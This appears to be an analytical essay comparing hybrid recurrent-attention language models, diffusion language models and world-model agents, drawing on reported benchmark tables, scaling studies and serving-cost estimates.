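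MiniMax used full attention in all 62 layers of its next model, M2. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pre-training, explained why in a post (Sun, in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*). While the team was developing Text-01, the hybrid looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, which covered general knowledge, mathematics and long documents. Small-scale hybrids also matched full attention, but at larger scale the hybrid was clearly worse at complex multi-step reasoning. The team then designed proxy tests for that weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But nobody knew whether those tests would still predict real performance at an even larger scale, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses that no one had thought to test.

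The most useful objection to all the small-scale comparisons, including those of Bae and colleagues, is that small models cannot do hard tasks with any kind of layer, so they will not reveal whether a layer that uses less compute performs worse only on those tasks. Sun adds that the compute needed for a statistically clear result grows enormously as tasks get harder, which is a problem for research meant to save compute.

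Sun's other reason was software. In theory, linear attention takes less compute than full attention beyond a few thousand tokens. In practice, existing linear layers leave much of the chip idle, are sensitive to low-precision arithmetic, and work poorly with prefix caching, which reuses stored results for text the model has already read. He thought all these problems could be solved.

Neither Sun nor *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the technical report, gives figures for the linear hybrid's deficit. The figures in the report concern a different design, a hybrid with sliding-window attention:

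| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating from a grammar book in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Fixing software bugs, after post-training | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Telecom customer service, after post-training | 32.5 | 21.0 |

As Sun described, the familiar benchmarks hid a large loss. A few agent tests went the other way, including retail customer service, where the sliding-window version led by 67.5 to 62.3. However, a sliding window discards distant text, whereas a recurrent layer summarises it. MiniMax also made these hybrids by converting a model partly trained with full attention. Sun notes that the heads that retrieve information form early in training and that later training can hardly change them, so a hybrid trained from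 the start might do better. The table is therefore good evidence about benchmarks but much weaker evidence about recurrence.

### Moonshot goes the other way

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published the opposite result in October 2025. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used the same recipe to train a hybrid and a full-attention model on 1.4 trillion tokens. The hybrid has 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Three of every four layers in it use Kimi Delta Attention, a version of Gated DeltaNet with a separate fading rate for each row of the memory matrix instead of one for each head. The remaining layers use multi-head latent attention, a form of full attention introduced by DeepSeek that stores one compressed list of numbers per token instead of separate keys and values for every head.

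On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, the full-attention model scored 47.2, a hybrid with the earlier Gated DeltaNet layer scored 47.9, and *Kimi Linear* scored 51.0, so most of the gain came from Kimi Linear's better recurrent layer. Zhang and colleagues report that Kimi Linear won on every task they evaluated, used up to 75% less cache, and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context.

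*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), from another developer, describes experiments with models of 5 to 15 billion parameters in which Kimi Delta Attention had a loss about 0.02 lower than Gated DeltaNet and scored 2 to 6 points higher on mathematics. This supports Moonshot's ranking of the two recurrent layers, but the comparison with full attention still relies on Moonshot's own runs.

MiniMax and Moonshot may both be right about their own models. MiniMax's earlier hybrid used plain linear attention, with full attention in one layer out of eight, compared with one in four in Kimi Linear. Weaker recurrent layers and fewer full-attention layers would both hurt most on tasks that chain several lookups, each depending on the last. But Kimi Linear, with 3 billion active parameters, was also small enough that it might not show the deficits MiniMax saw only at scale.

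### Testing the Kimi K3 claim

Moonshot AI then scaled up the design. *Kimi K3* (2026), the model's launch post, describes 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active for each token, and a million-token context. The model uses the same recurrent layer, Kimi Delta Attention, for 69 of its 93 layers. The other 24 use latent attention, which appears at every fourth layer and at the last.

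The post claims about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of the previous model, Kimi K2, meaning how much better the model gets for the compute spent on training it. In the abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot attributes the gain jointly to Kimi Delta Attention, a technique called attention residuals, a new way of routing tokens among 896 experts, and refined training and data recipes. The claimed gain is larger than any in the small-scale studies, but recurrence did not produce all of it.

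Attention residuals let each layer choose which earlier layers' outputs to draw on, and don't affect how the network remembers text. Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, attribute a 1.25-fold gain in compute efficiency to attention residuals alone. If the gains multiply, recurrence, expert routing, data and training methods together account for the remaining factor of 2. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, classes most of the architectural changes, including Kimi Delta Attention, as more efficient replacements for existing parts, and names attention residuals as the exception. So recurrence probably contributed well under a factor of 2 to training efficiency, but Moonshot has not published the comparison with a full-attention version of K3 needed to measure its contribution.

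More independent evidence exists on how good the finished model is. Within hours of launch, K3 topped the WebDev Arena leaderboard, where people compare websites built by unnamed models, according to GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card compares K3 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest closed models of the time. For ten of the benchmarks, all three models' scores come from outside evaluators or official leaderboards. K3 beats GPT-5.6 Sol on seven of the ten and Fable 5 on three. One of the wins over Fable 5 is uncertain, because Anthropic's safeguards downgraded Fable 5 on 40% of the tasks. Moonshot says that K3 trails both models overall and that users will notice the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

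The results are also relevant to MiniMax's worry about chained reasoning over long texts. On AA-LCR, a test of long-context reasoning, K3 scored 74.7, against 73.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.0 for Fable 5. On BrowseComp, which requires long web searches, K3 scored 90.4 when it kept up to a million tokens of history and 91.2 when the software condensed the history along the way. The gap would have been larger if K3 could not find things in its own context. But K3 fell well behind GPT-5.6 Sol on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, scoring 23.4 against 32.3. Its layers could be partly responsible, but so could its data or post-training.

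K3's rank among open models is also partly due to its size. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, which is less than half of K3's active count. A transformer as large as K3 might have done as well.

### What a hybrid costs to run

K3 has largely overcome the software objection, though its users lose some of the savings. A transformer's cache holds an entry for each token, so if two requests start with the same 50,000 tokens, the server can reuse just the entries for those tokens. A recurrent memory keeps only one state and overwrites it at each token. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) lists this among the ways K3 breaks the assumptions of existing software.

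One remedy is to save copies of the state at intervals. Chen and colleagues describe a serving program, vLLM, that saves a copy about every 32,000 tokens and another at the end of each prompt. If two requests share 50,000 tokens and the only saved copy is at 32,000, the server has to reprocess the last 18,000 shared tokens. The copies also add up, so a hybrid's memory use in service is not constant. Reuse matters commercially. Moonshot charges $0.30 per million cached input tokens and $3.00 per million uncached ones, and it says that more than 90% of input tokens in coding work are reused.

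According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), the part of K3's cache that grows with the text takes up 22.9 GiB at a million tokens, about a thirteenth of what the open transformer Llama 3.1 70B would need. With latent attention in all 93 layers, K3 would need about 89 GiB. So recurrence shrinks the cache by a factor of roughly 3.9, and latent attention, an improvement to the transformer, accounts for most of the remaining difference.

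### Sparse attention as the reply

Developers who stay with attention have also been reducing the computation it needs. In sparse attention, a quick scoring step selects a limited number of earlier tokens for each query, and the full calculation runs only on those. If the step selects 2,000 tokens from a text of a million, the full calculation shrinks 500-fold. The scoring step still covers every earlier token, but with much less arithmetic for each. Every key and value stays in storage, so the model can still retrieve any string exactly if the scoring step selects it. Recurrence saves storage as well as computation, but the model cannot recover information it has discarded.

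DeepSeek developed one such method and, according to Chen and colleagues, has since extended it with two compressed versions. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, adopted DeepSeek's method. Both companies were responding to the demands of AI agents, which repeatedly receive long tool outputs on top of a long stored context. With latent attention, the server must then either unpack the whole cache, which takes a lot of memory, or use up to 3.4 times as much compute per token.

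Sparse attention is also an alternative to the full attention layers inside hybrids. Chen and colleagues report that Jianlin Su, a prominent Moonshot researcher, said K3 kept full attention in its remaining layers because the team had not found a better design and did not want to change too many things at once. Chen and colleagues expect a future Kimi model to replace those layers. MiniMax wrote in the M2 report that attention whose computation grows more slowly than the square of the text length will become increasingly relevant, and that it is investing in the transition.

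### Overtaken or absorbed?

Several other developers have settled on the same mix. Alibaba combined Gated DeltaNet with full attention in Qwen3-Next and kept the design in Qwen3.5. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra are hybrids of Mamba and attention. A hybrid design does not guarantee quality, however. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on an unrelated family of open models, reports that its 36-billion-parameter model outscores the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra on a banking-agent test and on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work.

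Recurrence has arguably partly overtaken the transformer. Attention was the transformer's defining idea, and K3 uses it in only about a quarter of its layers. Controlled comparisons by separate groups, using different recurrent layers, have favoured hybrids at equal data and at equal compute. By the compute-multiple test, hybrids passed the plain transformer at small scale some time ago.

The other reading is that the transformer has absorbed recurrence, as it earlier absorbed mixture-of-experts layers and compressed caches. K3 still learns by predicting the next token, and developers can keep their existing data and most of their post-training methods. Most of its parameters are in the experts, which hybridisation does not change. The recurrent layers also need attention layers alongside them. In experiments by Bae and colleagues, raising the share of attention layers kept improving the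 loss until there were as many of them as recurrent layers.

I think transformers are absorbing recurrence rather than being replaced by it, mainly because of the trend in the layer mix. If recurrence were replacing attention, the share of attention layers should be falling as recurrent layers improve. Instead, it has risen and then levelled off, even though Kimi Delta Attention is a better recurrent layer than the ones it replaced. Bae and colleagues note that earlier hybrids used a high proportion of Mamba, with ratios such as seven recurrent layers to one attention layer. Kimi Linear had 7 attention layers out of 27, K3 has 24 out of 93, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* gives about one quarter as the most common share among 2026 models. In a forecast, I would therefore count hybrids mostly as another efficiency gain for transformers, unless a pure recurrent model, or one with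 far less attention, starts to win at K3's scale.

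## How far behind are diffusion language models, and is the gap closing?

Hybrids change a network's layers but still train it to predict the next token. Diffusion language models drop that objective, and training them takes much more compute as a result. In the latest controlled measurements, they need 3 to 13 times as much compute as next-token models, depending on the design. Better methods have reduced that multiple from the 16 or more found in earlier studies, but it has not fallen as training runs have grown.

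### Writing by filling in masks

Masked diffusion is the most common kind. For each training passage, software draws a random number t between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability t behind a mask symbol. If t is 0.3, about 614 of 2,048 tokens disappear. A transformer reads the damaged passage and assigns a probability to every possible token at each hidden position. Its attention runs in both directions, so it can use the words after a gap as well as those before it. The loss is

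L = average of (1/t) × Σᵢ −ln p(xᵢ | visible tokens)

The sum runs over the hidden positions i, and the average is taken over random choices of t and of the mask. The factor 1/t offsets the number of hidden tokens, so a lightly masked passage counts as much as a heavily masked one. It also makes training noisy, because at t = 0.01 only about 20 tokens are hidden and each is weighted 100 times. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Subham Sahoo and colleagues dropped the factor during training but kept it for scoring, and needed about 12% less compute to reach the same loss.

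The model starts writing from a row of masks, for example seven for the answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" On the first run the network predicts all seven tokens, and the software might keep only "capital", "of" and the full stop, because their probabilities are highest. It turns the other four back into masks. On the second run the network's input includes the three kept tokens, and the software might add "The", "Australia" and "is". The third run fills in "Canberra". An autoregressive model would have needed seven runs. Plain masked diffusion never changes a kept token, so it cannot correct an early mistake.

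Uniform diffusion damages text by swapping tokens for random ones from the vocabulary, so "The capital of Australia is Canberra" might become "The spoon of Australia is seventeen". The network can change any token in any round, including one it wrote earlier. Continuous diffusion adds random noise to the numbers that represent the text, much as image generators do with pictures.

Block diffusion, which most large diffusion models use, fills in masks only within the current block. Finished blocks never change, so a server can cache their keys and values as it does for an ordinary transformer. A model that works on the whole passage at once cannot do this and has to reprocess every token in each round.

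### Why any order is harder than left to right

An autoregressive model gets ten prediction tasks from a ten-token passage, one for each prefix, while a masked diffusion model can get 2¹⁰ = 1,024, one for each way of masking the passage. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for passages of any length. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues, 2025) calls masked diffusion strictly harder than autoregression, because left to right is only one of the orders a masked model has to handle. It calls uniform diffusion, which replaces tokens with random ones, strictly harder than masking. The task would be ordinary masking if the wrong tokens were marked, but the network has to find them as well as correct them.

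Each training step also carries less information, because masking scores the network on about half the tokens on average, while next-token prediction scores it on all of them. Attention in both directions makes about twice as many comparisons as left-to-right attention. Left to right is also an easy order to learn. Ni and colleagues cite experiments in which it gave a lower loss than other orders, a result they attribute to people writing in that order.

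The extra difficulty is a disadvantage when training text is plentiful but helps when it is scarce, because the model can get a new prediction problem from the same passage each time it sees it.

### From 16 times the compute to 3

The best-known estimate of the gap, from *Scaling up masked diffusion models on text* (Shen Nie and colleagues, 2025), is that masked diffusion needs 16 times the compute of an autoregressive model. In February 2026, Sahoo and colleagues also got 16 times with the standard loss, and 14 without the 1/t factor. Uniform diffusion needed 23 times the compute, and Eso-LM, which shuffles the tokens so that it can use one-directional attention and a cache, needed 32. Continuous diffusion needed 20 times the compute in a study that Wang and colleagues cite.

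In October 2026, Wang and colleagues reproduced the old result, then changed one thing at a time. Their plain masked model had a multiple of 17.8 at 10²⁰ FLOPs when scored in the usual way.

The first change was to the scoring and left the models as they were. The usual score is the loss above, which equals the average loss over all random orders of filling in the tokens. In use, though, a diffusion model fills in its most confident predictions first. Suppose a two-token text has probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 when the network fills in the left token first, and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 when it starts with the right one. (A perfect network would give the same total either way, but real ones don't.) The two losses are 1.20 and 1.71, and the usual score is their average, 1.46. If the confidence rule starts on the left, the loss of the model as people use it is 1.20. The rule chooses each position using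 only the tokens already filled in, so the order isn't picked afterwards to lower the loss. Exact scoring under this rule cut the multiple to 12.8.

The second change was to generate text in blocks. With 32-token blocks, the multiple fell to 9.6. Each training step took about twice as much compute, because the network has to process a clean copy of the text, as context for later blocks, alongside the masked copy. At equal compute, block models therefore took about half as many steps as the plain masked model but still reached a lower loss. The benefit of a fixed order between blocks seems to outweigh the loss of training steps.

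The third change splits the network into an encoder and a decoder. The encoder's early layers read only the clean text, and the decoder's later layers fill in the masked block using the encoder's output. Neither the clean text nor the masked block passes through every layer, so each step takes less compute. For 32-token blocks, the best split puts about 77% of the layers in the decoder. This lowered the multiple from 9.6 to 7.8. Nearly all large diffusion language models still use a single network.

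Smaller blocks reduced it further:

| Block size | One network | Encoder and decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Whole passage | 12.8 | not applicable |
| 32 tokens | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| 16 tokens | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| 8 tokens | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| 4 tokens | 4.1 | 3.0 |

A block of one token would simply be autoregression, so shrinking the blocks makes a diffusion model more like an autoregressive one. That change produced the largest proportional drop in the series, from 7.8 to 3.0. Of the other improvements, exact scoring improved the measured results without changing the models. Only the move from whole passages to 32-token blocks and the split network reduced the compute needed to train a recognisable diffusion model. Together they cut the multiple from 12.8 to 7.8.

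Four-token blocks also lose much of the speed that makes diffusion attractive, since one run can produce at most four tokens. Wang and colleagues regard blocks of 8 to 32 tokens as the practical range and include 4 mainly as a reference, so the fair figure for a well-designed model is between 4.6 and 7.8.

Larger training runs have not narrowed the gap so far. Between 3×10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOPs, the multiple for plain masked diffusion stayed between 12.4 and 12.8, while the multiple for the split network with 32-token blocks rose slightly, from 7.3 to 7.8. Wang and colleagues trained a few models at 3×10²⁰ FLOPs as a check. There, the split network trailed the autoregressive model by 0.297 in loss, close to the 0.294 that the fitted curves had predicted. The diffusion models' fitted exponents are slightly steeper than the autoregressive model's, but the difference is too small to support a forecast.

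Accuracy on eight standard tests broadly followed the same order as the loss, with the autoregressive models first and plain masked diffusion last. All the runs used one random seed and one learning rate, following the older study. Exact scoring fills in one token per run of the network, while deployed diffusion models fill in several at once to save time, so the multiples don't include any quality lost by doing that.

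### The claim that diffusion wins at scale

von Rütte and colleagues are more optimistic. They criticised the earlier scaling studies for fixing the learning rate and the batch size, which is the amount of text the network processes before each update, and for assuming that loss can fall to zero. They ran 510 training runs on models of 25 to 570 million parameters, with masking, uniform noise and three mixtures of the two, and chose the batch size and learning rate separately for each scale.

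They then tested their fitted curves on much larger models, including a uniform-diffusion model with 10 billion parameters trained with 10²² FLOPs. The results matched the predictions, even at 50 times the compute of the runs used for the fit. Uniform diffusion also gained on masking as compute grew, with a loss 3.2% higher than masking's at 10¹⁸ FLOPs but only 1.7% higher at 10²¹. This fits the idea that a harder task helps only once the network is big enough.

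Von Rütte and colleagues make the bolder claim that their 10-billion-parameter model matches the scaling trend of DeepSeek's autoregressive models from 2024, and that diffusion could overtake autoregression at very large scale because less of its loss is irreducible. The comparison is weakened because they trained no autoregressive models themselves, and DeepSeek used different text and a different tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer with longer tokens makes each prediction harder. Converting loss into bits per byte of text corrects for that, but no conversion corrects for differences in how predictable the text is.

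The diffusion figure also mixes two kinds of prediction. In a fifth of the samples, the model saw the opening of the passage undamaged, which makes the rest easier to fill in and lowers the loss. But von Rütte and colleagues used the random-order score, which overstates a diffusion model's loss. The sizes of both effects at this scale are unknown.

The argument from irreducible loss is even weaker. Wang and colleagues point out that the study's own fits gave an irreducible loss of about zero, and that the study ended up using a curve without that term, the form it had criticised.

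A controlled comparison at about the same scale went clearly against diffusion. Sahoo and colleagues trained four models of 1.7 billion parameters on the same 2.1 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 2×10²² FLOPs each by the usual rule of thumb. The autoregressive model won all six multiple-choice tests:

| Test | Autoregressive | Masked diffusion | Uniform diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 72.7% | 50.5% | 53.4% |
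| PIQA (everyday physics) | 78.1% | 62.2% | 62.7% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 71.9% | 62.8% | 59.6% |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 40.4% | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 41.9% | 39.2% | 39.0% |
| RACE (reading exams) | 36.2% | 34.7% | 35.0% |

Sahoo and colleagues scored the diffusion models in random order, but that can explain little of the gap, since exact scoring raised average accuracy by only about one point in Wang and colleagues' smaller models. The 10-billion-parameter model of von Rütte and colleagues also scored below the much smaller autoregressive model, with 61.8% on ARC-Easy and 66.3% on PIQA. But it was trained on unfiltered web text with no dedicated mathematics or code, so those two results are weak evidence about diffusion itself.

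One result favoured uniform diffusion. After further training on school mathematics problems, the uniform model solved 65.8% of the GSM8K test, against 62.9% for the autoregressive model and 58.8% for the masked one. The test has only 1,319 problems, so chance could explain much of the three-point lead over the autoregressive model. The uniform model was no faster, at 24.6 tokens per second against the autoregressive model's 25.6, because all the models wrote one token at a time from left to right.

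### Where diffusion already wins: repeated text

In all these compute comparisons, the models trained on each piece of text about once, so more compute also meant more text. Diffusion might therefore need 16 times the compute or 16 times as many tokens. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by training repeatedly on a fixed amount of text.

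Researchers trained 100 autoregressive and 100 masked diffusion models, with up to 2.5 billion parameters, on 25, 50 or 100 million tokens of web text, for up to 800 passes over the data. With 100 million tokens and a single pass, diffusion was far behind, with a loss of 10.65 against 7.07. The best autoregressive model reached 3.71 after 50 passes. Autoregressive models that trained for longer began to memorise the text and got worse on new text. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes, with no sign of memorising.

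To measure how quickly repetition loses its value, Prabhudesai and colleagues used a formula from earlier work on autoregressive models:

D′ = U + U × R × (1 − e^(−(E−1)/R))

U is the number of different tokens, E is the number of passes over them, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. A larger R means that repetition loses its value more slowly. The fitted R was about 32 for autoregressive models and about 500 for diffusion models. With these values, 100 passes over a text are as useful as fresh text about 31 times its length for an autoregressive model, and about 91 times its length for a diffusion model.

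In the paper's fit, the compute diffusion needs to catch up is proportional to U^2.174, where U is the amount of text, so doubling the text multiplies the required compute by 4.5. At 10²⁶ FLOPs, the formula implies that diffusion wins only if the developer has less than about 80 billion tokens. That is a very long extrapolation from a fit to at most 100 million tokens, and it is probably too pessimistic about diffusion.

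Ni and colleagues checked this at larger scale by training 1-billion-parameter models on 96 billion tokens in total and varying how many of those tokens were unique. With about 1.5 billion unique tokens or fewer, diffusion overtook autoregression on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage. With more, the autoregressive model was still ahead when training ended. Diffusion with 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as autoregression with 1.5 billion. Diffusion overtook autoregression sooner when the models were larger and slightly later when the text was better.

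They also trained two coding models of 1.7 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of Python, repeated about 150 times. The diffusion model took the lead early in training on the MBPP programming problems, but only near the end on HumanEval. By the rule of thumb, training used about 1.5×10²² FLOPs. Under the formula of Prabhudesai and colleagues, diffusion would have needed about 70 times as much compute to win with that amount of text. If the Python result is the better guide and the exponent still holds, the threshold below which diffusion wins at 10²⁶ FLOPs rises to several hundred billion tokens. Frontier developers have trillions, and Kimi Linear, a mid-sized model, trained on 1.4 trillion. So diffusion probably doesn't win for general-purpose text models, but it could for models trained on a single programming language, medical records or robot logs.

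Using that advantage takes a lot of compute. Ni and colleagues estimate that a diffusion model needs more than 100 times the training FLOPs of an autoregressive one to reach its best performance on limited text. The absolute scores are also low. After 480 passes over 1 billion tokens, a diffusion model scored 56% on HellaSwag and 33% on MMLU, compared with 41% and 29% for an autoregressive model. Guessing gives about 25% on each.

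Researchers disagree about why diffusion copes better with repeated training data, and the answer determines whether transformers can do the same. Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute it to the variety of orders in which diffusion models learn to predict tokens. When they trained an autoregressive model on 16 different orderings of each passage, its loss came close to that of diffusion. Hiding some of the autoregressive model's input did not help in their tests. Ni and colleagues found that it did, as did dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, but neither closed the gap. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) instead attributes most of the advantage to the random hiding of tokens and little to the diffusion objective. In its experiments, autoregressive models with dropout and weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, matched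 or beat diffusion.

The three studies used different models and settings. Ni and colleagues also tested input masking and dropout separately, so a well-chosen combination might have done better. If the sceptical result holds, a developer short of training text could keep the autoregressive model and change how it is trained. Developers can already have a language model rewrite each passage in several ways. Ni and colleagues note that this has worked well for autoregressive models, although it takes an expert to design the process.

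Prabhudesai and colleagues based their crossover on loss, which Ni and colleagues found can mislead. When an autoregressive model trains repeatedly on the same text, it becomes overconfident and its loss on new text rises. Its accuracy on multiple-choice tests can still improve, because the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers keeps widening. A crossover in loss may therefore come well before a crossover in usefulness. Direct accuracy tests do support diffusion, though. With 500 million tokens of training data, Prabhudesai and colleagues' best diffusion model beat their best autoregressive one on seven of nine tests.

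### Where diffusion already wins: speed

Diffusion models can use the arithmetic units that sit idle when a lightly loaded chip generates one token at a time. Mamba-3 was designed to reduce the same waste. Wang and colleagues estimate that the number of operations per byte fetched from memory is roughly the number of requests handled together times the block size. An H100 can do roughly 300 operations per byte. With 16 requests, an autoregressive model uses about 16 of these, while a diffusion model with 16-token blocks uses up to 256.

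By the same estimate, the advantage is gone at 256 simultaneous requests, because an autoregressive model already keeps the chip busy and producing several tokens per run would mostly add work. Diffusion is therefore most useful to someone running a model on their own machine, or to a service that sells very quick replies and keeps its batches small, and less useful to a large provider that can fill every batch.

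Writing tokens in parallel also takes more arithmetic in total. Ni and colleagues calculate that if a whole-passage diffusion model takes as many rounds as there are tokens, it needs 16 times the FLOPs of an autoregressive model for a 16-token answer and about 4,700 times for a 4,096-token answer. Block diffusion avoids most of this extra arithmetic by reusing its cache, and taking fewer rounds reduces it further.

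However, using fewer rounds can make the text worse. Suppose the next two tokens should be either "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. The network gives "New" and "Los" 50% each at the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" 50% each at the second. If the software draws both tokens in the same round, half of the results are "New Angeles" or "Los York". If it draws one token and then runs the network again, the second token will match the first. Always taking the most likely token doesn't solve this, because the most likely tokens at the two positions may not fit together.

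Neighbouring tokens tend to depend on each other most. Sahoo and colleagues report that earlier block diffusion models produced degenerate text when they took few rounds, because they filled in consecutive tokens together. Eso-LM's sampler reduces the problem by filling in tokens that are far apart together. Uniform diffusion can instead correct such mistakes in a later round, for example by changing "Los York" to "New York".

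Sahoo and colleagues generated 1,000 samples from each of their smaller models and used Llama 2, an autoregressive model, to measure how predictable the text was, counting more predictable text as better. The autoregressive models wrote the best text, and nothing beat them at speeds below 200 tokens per second. Uniform diffusion gave the best quality between 200 and 400 tokens per second and again above 600, and Eso-LM gave the best in between. Masked diffusion was not the best at any speed, although it had the lowest loss of the diffusion models, so ranking by loss can hide which design is more useful in practice. These were research models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, and predictability is only a rough measure of quality.

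Most figures for larger diffusion models come from their developers. The 2.5-fold speed-up that Wang and colleagues cite for open models, at comparable accuracy, comes from the reports on Fast-dLLM v2 (up to 7 billion parameters) and Nemotron-TwoTower (30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for any one token). The tenfold figure comes from Inception Labs, which sells a diffusion model called Mercury. A vendor's speed figure depends on the hardware, the batch size and the model chosen for comparison, so the tenfold claim is weak evidence of how diffusion would compare with an autoregressive model of equal quality under the same load.

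Even the smaller speed-up could make up for the extra training cost. If it cuts the running cost to 40% of the autoregressive model's, a diffusion model with a compute multiple between 4.6 and 7.8 becomes cheaper overall once the autoregressive model's lifetime running cost exceeds 6 to 11 times its training cost. A very popular model might reach that level, but popular models also run in large batches, where the speed-up is smallest.

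Developers can avoid much of the training compute by starting from a pretrained autoregressive model. Dream's developers did this for their 7-billion-parameter diffusion model, and the full title of the Nemotron-TwoTower report describes "diffusion language modeling with pretrained autoregressive context". The compute multiples apply to training from scratch, so they are a poor guide to the compute needed for a conversion. A converted model benefits from every improvement in autoregressive pretraining, but it also depends on someone continuing to do it. Diffusion could then take over much of fast text generation while autoregressive training still limited how capable the models are.

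## Can agents that plan with learned world models outdo language-model agents?

Unlike hybrids and diffusion language models, which learn from text, world models learn from the results of actions. In robotics, policies that also learn to predict the scene have recently beaten similar policies that learn only to act. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of acting in unfamiliar games, language models lead, and the most successful explicit world models are programs that language models write as they play.

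### One planning cycle

A world model is a function f that takes the state of an environment and an action, and predicts the next state and the reward:

(ŝₜ₊₁, r̂ₜ) = f(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the action, and r̂ₜ is the reward, a number for how much that step helps with the task. The hats mark predictions. Because the output includes a state, an agent can feed that state back in with another action and look several steps ahead. Planning means searching for the sequence of actions with the highest total predicted reward. If the task has no reward signal, the planner can score a sequence by how close its predicted end state is to a goal.

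Suppose a robot arm has to bring its gripper to a cup. An encoder turns the camera image into a list of numbers, the state, and does the same for a photograph of the goal. The planner draws, say, 500 random sequences of five movements, and the world model predicts where each one leads. The planner keeps the 50 sequences that end closest to the goal and draws 500 new ones near them. After a few rounds, the sequences cluster around a good plan. The arm makes only the first movement, the camera takes a new picture, and planning starts again. Engineers call this search the cross-entropy method, and *RoboJEPA* (2026), a study of how to scale up robot world models, uses it to control its robots.

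If each predicted step is right 95% of the time, a ten-step plan is right throughout only about 60% of the time. Replanning after every movement limits the damage from wrong predictions, because each new plan starts from a real picture and earlier errors don't build up.

### Predicting representations: the V-JEPA line

LeCun introduced the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, in 2022. V-JEPA is its video version. During training, software hides part of a video. The encoder turns the visible part into numbers, and a second network, the predictor, uses them to predict the numbers the encoder would produce for the hidden part. The training error is the distance between the predicted and actual numbers. The network can leave out unpredictable details, such as the position of each leaf on a tree moving in the background.

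The network could meet this objective without learning anything if its encoder gave the same numbers for every video, because the predictor would then always be right. V-JEPA avoids this by taking its targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

The second version, which Meta released in 2025, has 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on more than a million hours of internet video. Researchers then froze the encoder and used only 62 hours of robot recordings to train a predictor that also takes actions as input, according to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026). This training used no data from the test robots, no rewards and no task-specific examples.

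*V-JEPA 2* (2025) tested its world model on robot arms in two laboratories. Over seven tasks the model succeeded 69% of the time on average, against 32% for Octo, an earlier model that maps images straight to actions. It picked up a cup and put it down elsewhere in 80% of attempts, against 15% for Octo, and did the same with a box in 65%, against 10%. But in a separate grasping task, it grasped the box in only 25% of attempts. The success rates in each laboratory are all multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten attempts per task, so any single figure is rough.

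For pick-and-place, a person also gave the robot photographs of two intermediate goals as well as the final one, and choosing those intermediate goals is arguably the hardest part of the plan. Planning was slow too. The survey gives about 16 seconds per action, so a run of 18 actions would take almost five minutes of computation. Planning by generating full video frames took about 4 minutes per action under comparable conditions, so predicting representations saves a lot of time, but the method is still much slower than a person's hand.

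### Generated worlds: the Genie line

Google's Genie models generate an environment as video, one frame at a time, in response to a user's or agent's actions. They learn by predicting the next frame, but internet video comes without a record of which buttons the player pressed. The first Genie, which had 11 billion parameters and trained on about 30,000 hours of footage from two-dimensional platform games, inferred the actions instead. One part of the network had to describe the change between two successive frames with one of only eight codes, and the codes came to stand for consistent moves such as jumping or going left.

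Google's researchers then tested whether the codes could help an agent in CoinRun, a game outside the training set. They labelled videos of expert play with the inferred codes, trained an agent to imitate that play, and used 200 examples with known button presses to match codes to buttons. The agent scored as well as one that had learned from the true button presses, but it did not plan inside the generated world.

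A generated world has two disadvantages for planning. It comes with no reward, so someone has to decide what counts as success. Its frames can also look convincing while getting the physics wrong, which matters little to a player but could ruin a plan.

### Practising inside the model: the Dreamer line

Dreamer uses its world model mainly during training. The world model first learns from recordings of play, and then a policy, the network that chooses actions, trains inside it by reinforcement learning. The policy picks an action, the world model predicts the next state and reward, and the policy adjusts to increase its reward. After training, the policy acts without searching at each step, so it avoids the long delays of V-JEPA 2. According to *RoboJEPA*, an earlier version called DayDreamer learned to walk and handle objects on physical robots.

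*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, a 2-billion-parameter agent that was the first to obtain a diamond in the game Minecraft after learning only from recordings, without playing the real game. It far outperformed VPT, OpenAI's earlier agent, while using a hundredth of the data, but it still found a diamond in under 1% of its attempts. Getting one takes a long chain of steps, from cutting wood to making an iron pickaxe, and ten steps that each worked 60% of the time would all succeed only about 0.6% of the time.

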